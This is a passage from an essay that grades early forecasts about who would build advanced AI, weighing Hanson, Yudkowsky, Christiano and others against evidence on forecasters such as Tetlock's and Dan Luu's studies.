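Another objection was that the review was too kind to Hanson. According to this objection, his admiration for Cyc implied that intelligence would need a lot of custom engineering for different skills, and anyone who believed that should have been astonished by the success of deep learning. Counting his Cyc forecast as one miss among several claims may understate how badly it fits with what happened. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also treats Hanson's miss on brain emulation as more serious than the review does, and suggests that it probably makes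 his position less relevant than it was in 2008.

Yudkowsky disagrees with the review's overall verdict. In an exchange with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he claimed that later events had supported his side of the debate more than Hanson's. He also credited two other people with bold predictions that came true. Demis Hassabis had bet that deep learning would work at all, and Dario Amodei had predicted that simply adding more layers would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3. The two now run two of the three leading developers. Both forecasts were about the method, and each man acted on his own forecast, which is one reason they lead.

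### Garfinkel's list and Ngo's reply

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) had the narrower purpose of persuading people to give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than those of other thoughtful people who had long studied the subject. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel listed predictions of Yudkowsky's that he considered dramatic and overconfident, and described them as "cherry-picked". He wrote that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something.

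Two of Garfinkel's main examples concern who would build AI. One was SIAI's guess that its own program would surpass people in about 2008 or 2010. The other was the idea of a team in a basement building advanced AI. He thought the arguments for that idea had been weak even in 2008.

He also gave some evidence that SIAI rated its own work highly. In its 2001 documentation for the programming language Flare, SIAI promised solutions to problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. In about 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that his latest theory might let the project "get by with fewer people", provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that had built on these ideas, though he admitted he had not properly read some of the technical documents.

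One reader of the LessWrong link-post to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* asked why anyone would post something they knew to be strongly misleading. The question is fair, because a list of someone's worst forecasts shows that they can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel wrote that he should either have defended his advice about deference properly or dropped it, and that he should have explained where the examples came from. A few years before the post, he had read old white papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. For the post, he used the examples that first came to mind, then realised that he couldn't show they were representative. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and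 overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

Ngo thought the post went much too far. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that developing original ideas is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought people with cleaner records had mostly avoided big claims, and that many could not have come up with the important ideas. In his view, originality should count for much more than calibration, or how well a person's stated probabilities match how often things happen.

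Garfinkel answered that whether someone is an unusually original thinker is a separate question from whether to trust their probabilities. Another commenter showed why the probabilities can matter. Someone who thinks AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone will think that preventing deadly pandemics has only one ten-thousandth of the value it would otherwise have for human survival, while a 50% chance would only halve that value.

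The forecasts of the 2000s support both men. In 2005, Yudkowsky's writing gave readers good reason to think hard about AI that improves itself, which most researchers were ignoring, but it was poor evidence that ten people could build it. A student choosing what to study might have gained a lot from his original ideas, but a donor deciding whether SIAI could build such an AI needed his forecasts to be well calibrated.

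People also disagreed about what counts as a track record. One critic of Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term for forecasters with formal numerical scores. Another reader noted that this critic had welcomed Garfinkel's list, which has no such scores. The critic replied that it is reasonable to point out the errors of someone who says he has anticipated things well. By the strict standard, nobody in this debate has a track record, and the archives would be nearly useless as evidence about forecasting. Informal evidence still has some value if people apply the same standard to hits and misses.

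### How small is a small group?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) cited two of Yudkowsky's predictions as reasons to doubt his understanding of how research works. Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson, and he had predicted that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry.

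Readers disagreed about whether Christiano was calling the second prediction false. His sentence applies "incorrectly" to the Higgs prediction, but the grammar leaves it unclear whether the word also covers the prediction about the small group. One person who had called the second prediction a failure withdrew that wording and said Christiano was offering it as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment. That reading is better, because nobody had built AGI by 2022 and the prediction could not strictly have failed yet.

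In a comment elsewhere, Christiano wrote more bluntly that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008, because AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts. Another participant replied that small teams had repeatedly produced the best systems, and that nine smart people with about $10 million could probably build one within a year or two. Christiano agreed that fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, and thought the same might be true of GPT-3, depending on how one counted the people who built the computing systems. But he said that the number was rising and that neither model was anywhere near taking over the world.

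About ten months later OpenAI published the credits for GPT-4, and somebody counted roughly 290 names. The defender of small teams accepted this as counterevidence and said he had become more doubtful over the past year, though he still expected many small groups to stay less than a year behind the leaders. This is one of the few places in the argument where someone stated a view clearly enough for a single number to count against it, and then revised it.

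Christiano had also offered to bet on the next five years. He expected that big models would remain the best, that budgets and teams would keep growing, and that AI tools would take closer to a year than a week to double in usefulness. He has been right about the budgets. These forecasts extended existing trends, and someone who believed them in 2022 would have had a fairly good idea of who would lead in 2026.

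### Futurists, foxes and hedgehogs

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analyzed tens of thousands of predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics. On average the experts did little better than chance. Those he called hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea, did worse than those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field.

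In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu did a similar check of well-known futurists' old predictions. He started from Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid choosing people whose records he already knew. All the futurists he checked had poor records. Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the predictions behind that figure and got 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%.

Kurzweil's main mistake, according to Luu, was to assume that exponential growth would continue nearly everywhere and to round up data to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. In the United States the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years. His approach led to smaller errors about the price of computing, which had fallen exponentially for decades, so he could be roughly right about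 computers but unreliable on most other subjects.

Since everyone on the list did badly, Luu added some people he remembered as good predictors, though he admits this makes the comparison less fair. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very cautious predictions and taking the other side of bad bets. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%. Luu couldn't score Microsoft's early leaders because they rarely gave dates, but he found their picture of the future uncannily accurate. Apart from Caplan, the people who did well knew their subject deeply. Good predictors also tended to learn from their errors. The people who did badly had a few big ideas and only a superficial knowledge of everything else.

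Luu's scoring is open to dispute. *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to the study, takes a quite different view of how to evaluate track records. In a link-post to the study, Linch (2022) noted that Luu's conclusion contradicts earlier, kinder assessments, including one by Holden Karnofsky.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both look like what Tetlock called hedgehogs, forecasters who rely on one big idea. Hanson explained most things with economics, and Yudkowsky with his theory of intelligence. Tetlock's results were a reason to distrust both of them, especially about events fifteen or twenty years away. Sandberg was more of a fox, drawing on many ideas, and perhaps for that reason he made no scorable forecast of who would build advanced AI.

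Luu's point about deep knowledge fits the people who named the right kind of builder or the right method. Larry Page knew how much computing power Google had and how the company used it, and Amodei was working on large neural networks when he bet on them. But inside knowledge was not enough. Peter Norvig also worked at Google, yet he doubted that progress was accelerating. The specialists at AGI-09 knew their field well, but most of them expected a different method to succeed.

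### One outcome and a biased archive

All these comparisons use a very small sample. The forecasters influenced one another, so the eight rows in the table amount to fewer than eight independent tests. One person may also have done well with a method that would fail for most people. Hanson's success with economics is weak evidence about what other economists would have predicted.

The grades also rest on a single outcome. If Thiel had turned DeepMind down in 2010, or if Google had kept the Transformer secret in 2017, the leading developers might be different, and some of the grades would change. A good forecaster in 2005 might have given a government project a 30% chance, and nothing since then shows that this would have been unreasonable.

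The surviving archives over-represent people who liked to argue in public. Officials and company managers who thought about AI in 2005 mostly wrote memos that nobody outside their organisations has seen, and some of them may have forecast the industry of 2026 better than anyone on SL4. Sandberg pointed out that people who believed a seed AI would be easy to build had a reason to stay silent. The people who posted most were outsiders with time and strong opinions, so the archives may make the period's forecasting look worse than it was.

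Hindsight affects the choice of what to score. Resources seem an obvious thing to grade now that data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, but somebody drawing up the list in 2005 might have asked instead which country would lead, or whether the builders would know how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky would have done much better than most of his critics on the safety question, because he said that safety would be hard, and developers still can't reliably make AI safe.

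Steven Byrnes would object to the grades on resources. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he complains that most AI safety researchers regard the brain in a basement as extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted. He thinks they are extrapolating from language models, and he points out that simple, valuable inventions such as wheels on suitcases have sometimes come many years later than they could have. If someone does find his much cheaper way to build a mind, he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train one. Every "right" in the resources column would then apply only to the years before that discovery, and the forecasters who bet on server farms would have been right only about an earlier kind of AI.
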